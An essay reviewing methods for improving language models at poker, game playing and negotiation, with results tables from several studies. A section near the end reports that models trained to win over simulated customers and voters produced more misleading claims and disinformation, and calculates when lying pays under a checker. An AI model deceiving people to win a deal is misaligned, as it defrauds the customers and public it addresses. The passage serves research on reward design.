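A strategic player has to read the situation, estimate what the others know and want, choose an action and, in games like poker, randomize among its actions. A remedy helps only if it fixes the step where the player fails. Telling GPT-4o-mini what its counterpart was hiding, for example, hardly improved its bargaining, so better information doesn't help every weak player.

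| Step | Example of a failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | Mistaking two suits for one | Ordinary code that describes the position |
| Estimating hidden states | Ignoring what a seller's concessions reveal | A program that lists the possibilities, or a prompt that asks for an estimate |
| Choosing an action | Flying in stock when it isn't worth the cost | A solver, a search program or expert rules |
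| Mixing actions | Raising only with the very best hands | A solver's frequencies and a random-number tool |
| Several steps at once | Conceding whenever a counterpart applies pressure | Training on results |

### Borrowing a solver's answer

A poker solver is a program that computes near-equilibrium play. Before giving a model access to one, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, looked for flaws in how models reason about poker. They found that models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong and took actions that contradicted their own reasoning. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

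The researchers first tried to fix these flaws through training alone. They had Qwen2.5-7B imitate about 5,000 of the solver's decisions, each with an expert-style explanation written by a language model. They then trained one version on the chips it won or lost in self-play, and another on a grade for every action:

reward(a) = (r(a) − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r(a) is the action's regret, which is how much better the action would have done than the solver's current strategy. The average and standard deviation are over all available actions.

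The table shows results for Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker. GPT-4.1-mini scored the written reasoning from 0 to 2. The last column gives the chips won or lost over 100 games against a near-equilibrium program.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Principled reasoning | Correct facts | Action fits reasoning | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Imitation, then training on chips | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 |
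| Imitation, then a grade for every action | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 |
| ToolPoker (asks the solver) | near 2 | near 2 | near 2 | −3.0 |

The version trained on chips wrote much more like an expert than the untrained model but played worse. Up to 14 chips can change hands in one game, so a single result over 100 games is noisy, but the trained version did worse against all seven opponents that both versions faced.

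ToolPoker, the researchers' final system, sends one query to the solver and gets back a recommended action, along with data such as the chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands. It then writes its reasoning and acts. A perfect copy of the solver would break even on average, so a loss of 3 chips is close to the best result copying can achieve. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a much larger game, ToolPoker lost 5 chips to a near-equilibrium program, while the untrained model lost 101.

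### Expert rules, one decision at a time

PokerSkill, built by Li and colleagues, works without a solver during play. Ordinary code first describes the position, including the type of hand (one of 23) and the pattern of betting so far (one of about 60). This prevents errors like one by Claude Opus 4.6, which held three fours but wrote that it had a king and a queen. The code then adds only the expert advice for that position to the prompt.

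It also limits how much betting a hand can justify. Every type of hand starts with one budget for betting and another for calling, and each bet uses up part of them:

budget left = starting budget − sum of the weights of earlier bets

Larger bets have larger weights. A player with a pair of the highest card on the table can typically bet in two rounds and call in all three, while a player with a middling pair can call in only one or two. The code lists the actions that the remaining budgets allow, and the model picks one.

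The table gives the results against GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per hundred hands, with one standard error.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules without a model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules alone lost as much as GPT-5.5 alone, but the two together lost less than half as much. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

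The version without a model always took the first action on the list, and the list isn't in order of quality, so comparing against that version doesn't show that the model supplies the judgment that the rules lack. Choosing well from a short list of sensible actions may not require much strategic reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the contributions of the rules and the model. They could do so by letting a much weaker model choose from the same lists.

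Because GTO Wizard AI never punishes predictable play, these results don't show that the models became harder to exploit.

### Explaining why a hand should mix

Solvers output how often to take each action, but not why. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) turned a solver's frequencies into short explanations and tested whether these helped models predict how often the solver would take each action.

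In one case, the player holds a ten and a nine, the table shows 8-6-5, and the opponent has just raised. An unaided model mostly folds, because the player doesn't even have a pair yet. The solver never folds, and instead sometimes calls and sometimes raises. A seven would give the player the best possible hand, and if the player always folded hands like this, opponents would know that a seven could not have helped the player.

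To explain such a case, the researchers trained a small decision tree to imitate more than 250 million of the solver's decisions. For each test hand, they looked for a hand in the same public situation that the solver plays differently, here a jack and a four, which it folds. They found where the tree separates the two hands and put that difference into words. They gave the model this explanation, but not the solver's frequencies for the test hand, and had it estimate the probability of each action.

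| Help in the prompt | Average error per action |
|---|---|
| None | 21.1 percentage points |
| The solver-derived numbers, without explanation | 25.6 |
| The hand's path through the tree | 17.3 |
| The comparison with another hand | 10.0 |

These are averages over eight model configurations. The raw numbers made the predictions worse, so the models needed to know which differences mattered. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the comparisons reduced the error from 17.4 points to 10.5.

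However, the researchers needed the solver to find the right comparison for every test hand, so the experiment shows only that models can apply a good explanation, not that they have learned to produce one. Foster's experiment with letters also showed that stating the right probabilities is easier than following them, so a player would still need a random-number tool.

### Writing the game as a program

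Poker has excellent solvers, but an unfamiliar game has none. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the missing program itself. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the rules and the records of five games played at random.
2. It writes Python code for the legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player sees and who wins.
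3. Automatic tests compare the code with the recorded games, and the model corrects any errors.
4. At every turn, a search program uses the code to simulate 1,000 possible continuations and picks the most promising move.

For games with hidden information, the model also writes code that generates histories consistent with what the player has seen. In poker, this code deals the opponent a hand they could still have.

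The resulting players beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its own moves. Four of the ten games were new ones invented by the researchers, so memorised strategy can't explain the result. In the five games without hidden information, the players did about as well as the same search using the true rules.

Gin rummy was the main failure. After 500 attempts to correct it, the code predicted only about three quarters of the test moves correctly, probably because the scoring has so many stages. The player still beat Gemini, which often forfeited by failing to make a valid move.

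This method fixes how the assistant reads the rules and plans moves, but does much less to improve its beliefs about other players. The tests check that a generated hand is possible, not how likely it is. A poker player who sees a large raise should suspect a strong hand, but the tests don't require the code to make that inference.

The program can also be wrong about a rule that matters mainly in competent play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. When the written rules left it out, a model's program could pass every test, since none of the sampled games had used the rule, and still lose. A player that planned without the rule won about 40% of its games, compared with about 50% in a fair match.

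The expected harm from missing a rule in this way is

harm = cost of missing the rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the share of random games in which the rule matters and N is the number of games in the test. With r at 2.5%, a test of five games misses the rule 88% of the time and a test of 200 games misses it less than 1% of the time. But when Aguilar Martín showed models examples of the missing rule, they still didn't work it out. They could turn written rules into code but, in these experiments, couldn't recover an unwritten one from play.

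In another game, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks of its inferences about hidden information and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. Developers should therefore test such programs in the positions that skilled opponents will try to reach.

### Writing the player as a program

A model can also write code for a player instead of code for the game. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to program a bot for StarCraft, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. The models could play practice games against existing bots and study the records. After the hour ended, each bot played without further help.

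GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest bots written by people. Each model's 270 games came from five attempts.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong bots. GPT-6 Astra started playing strong bots early, while its own bot was still losing. This correlation doesn't prove that practising against strong bots causes better results, since a more capable model may have a working bot ready sooner. And Claude Fable 5.1 came close to third place while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

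The 7% also reflects programming skill as well as strategic reasoning. A good plan fails if the code moves units clumsily, and models that scored higher in olympiad programming tended to score higher here. An hour is also very little time. But the result does show that being able to write a program doesn't guarantee that the program will play well.

### Telling a negotiator what counts as a good deal

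Negotiations rarely have rules complete enough to program. Another approach is to give the model a formula for judging deals. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score a buyer's result as

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's share of the gap between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay. NP is the drop in price from the seller's first offer, as a share of the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. AR is how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The formula predicted those choices better than profit did (0.80 against 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1).

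Suppose the van's seller first asks for £7,500 but would accept £6,000, and the florist values the van at £7,000. At £6,300, CS is 0.7, NP is 0.8 and AR is 1, so the score is 2.52. At £6,900 the score is still 1.56, although the florist gains only £100 instead of £700. Closing a deal on the right item therefore adds a lot to the score, even at a poor price.

With the formula and feedback in the prompt, models started to estimate the seller's cost from its concessions and to calculate what each price would be worth. Against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, the average score of six buyers rose from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product on offer. The buyers made deals about as often as before, so the improvement came from better terms. With several products on offer, the average rose from 1.54 to 1.79.

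These scores partly measure whether the models followed the prompt, since it contained the formula. In the single-product case, a simple rule that steadily raised the offer from half the budget to all of it scored higher for two of the six buyers, even though it closed fewer deals.

Oh and colleagues also trained a small model on negotiations that people preferred, drawn from markets in which the parties could mislead each other. They then tested it in nine kinds of market with an unfamiliar seller. Its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when there were several products, but only from 1.325 to 1.332 when there was only one. So some of the skill carried over, but only where the buyer had to weigh alternatives.

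### Training on results

Maloo's essay recommends outcome-based training, which had already helped small models with bandits and tic-tac-toe in Schmied and colleagues' experiments. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the economic value of its deals obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. It kept its advantage against hostile counterparts and against stronger ones it hadn't met in training. This is good evidence for Maloo's view that the kind of training matters as well as a model's general ability.

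The result of training depends heavily on what the reward leaves out. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), reinforcement learning made models less selective about deals. The reward was zero both when an agent sensibly walked away and when it accepted a loss. A florist's agent that paid £7,400 for the van would have scored the same as one that refused, so the reward did not teach it to refuse. The proposed fix is to penalise loss-making deals.

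*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes the opposite pressure, because its sellers score less for failing to agree than for accepting the worst possible contract. Such sellers can learn to trade one term for another, but they are unlikely ever to learn to walk away. A developer would have to change the reward before using them where both the firm and its customers have alternatives.

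Using real outcomes would avoid some of these design errors, but they arrive slowly and are noisy. Suppose a new version of an agent closes 52% of its deals and the old one closes 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a firm would need about 10,000 negotiations with each version. At 50 negotiations a month in total, that would take 33 years, and the firm still wouldn't know which message made the difference. In Leduc Hold'em, Dai and colleagues found that grading every action worked better than using the final result, but the grades came from a solver, which few businesses have.

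### Self-play and new games

In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself, so it doesn't have to wait for results and its opponent improves as it does. But a model that sees only a few games may learn rules of thumb that don't work in other games. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of learning that a king beats a queen, which helps only in the card game it was learned from.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write more games. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game on which the two versions disagreed. This check would catch many coding errors, but not a rule missing from the description. This process produced 29 families of two-player games.

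Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate a larger model playing these games, then trained by playing against itself. Its average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play. With the same number of recorded games, increasing the variety from four families of games to 23 raised the score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5.

However, 17.0 of the 19.4 points came from imitating a larger model, not from competition. Imitating the same model on ordinary reasoning problems would have brought the score to 60.8. The tests show that playing games can improve general reasoning, but they don't involve an opponent, so a developer who wants a better negotiator still has to test it in negotiations.

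*MARSHAL* (2025) comes closer to that, reporting that self-play improved how models worked together in multi-agent systems. Its training games, which *One Model, All Roles* (2026) lists as tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, all had two players. With more players, it is harder to tell whose action caused the result, and what a model learns is less stable because the other players' strategies keep changing.

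An agent's training opponents also affect how it plays. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), small specialist agents learned a card game with hidden information by playing a league of other agents, and beat two open language models. Some training methods produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others produced agents that narrowly beat almost everyone. The agent that won the most games did not beat the most opponents. A firm whose agent will face determined professionals should prefer one that narrowly beats almost everyone, even if it wins fewer games overall.

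### Practising on simulated people

An agent that will deal with people needs to practise with partners that behave like people. Developers often use language models to play customers, but *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that these tend to be predictable, cooperative and well organised. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with the people. The simulators also gave consistently positive feedback, while the people were often dissatisfied.

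Cooperative simulated customers are a serious problem for strategic training because they never punish a weak move. For example, an agent could learn to ask customers for their budget directly because simulated customers always answer.

Training with simulated people can improve an AI's results with real ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that human tests confirmed the gains from one training system that used simulated users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9% of comparisons by simulated customers and 56.2% of comparisons by real people (520 of 925). The improvement was small but carried over in full, at least for a choice between two texts. It may carry over less well to negotiation, where people have many more ways to behave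 differently from a simulation.

### When winning pays for deception

El and Zou were mainly interested in what else two small models learned when trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. Although the prompts told the models to stay truthful, harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons for the simpler of two training methods.

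The additional false claims could explain more of the models' gains in some cases than in others. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. That increase can explain at most about 0.3 points of the model's 5.9-point lead, so most of the lead must have come from something else. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% while its share of wins rose by 7.5 points, so false claims could explain up to two fifths of that gain. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

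Training an agent to win therefore need not make it deceptive, but nothing in a reward for winning prevents deception. Suppose a lie raises the chance of a £300 profit from 50% to 60%, which makes the lie worth £30 on average. If a checker catches 5% of lies, the penalty has to exceed £600 to make lying unprofitable on average. A £200 penalty would still train the agent to lie.

The agent also has to learn where deception is acceptable, and it can't learn this from a reward based only on winning. Bluffing is part of poker, and a buyer may keep their limit secret, but a seller who invents a safety feature is committing fraud.

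### Reasoning or delegating

Dai and colleagues train ToolPoker by rewarding it for choosing the same action as the solver, so when it plays well, the solver has chosen the move. Its near-perfect scores for reasoning are evidence that it can explain a correct answer it has been given, which is a useful skill but different from choosing the move itself. A planning engine chose Cicero's moves in much the same way.

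Delegating to a tool is fine for someone who only wants good results in a known game, but it can fall short when the tool solves a slightly different problem from the one the player faces. For example, equilibrium play can win less from a poor opponent than play that exploits the opponent's mistakes, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Leduc Hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from one of the weaker programs, while ToolPoker won 18. This result fits the theory, but 100 games per pairing is only weak evidence.

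It matters even more when nobody has defined the game. A solver could calculate a fair price for the van from each side's price limit and patience, but it couldn't account for whether the florist needs the van by Friday until someone noticed that delivery was negotiable and included it. The agents that write their own game programs define more of the game themselves than ToolPoker does, but they too start from rules that a person has written.

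To test how much a model understands, researchers could change the game without changing the solver. For example, if ToolPoker had to play for a prize that made folding worthless, the solver's advice would be wrong. A player that reasons strategically would notice this and ignore the advice.
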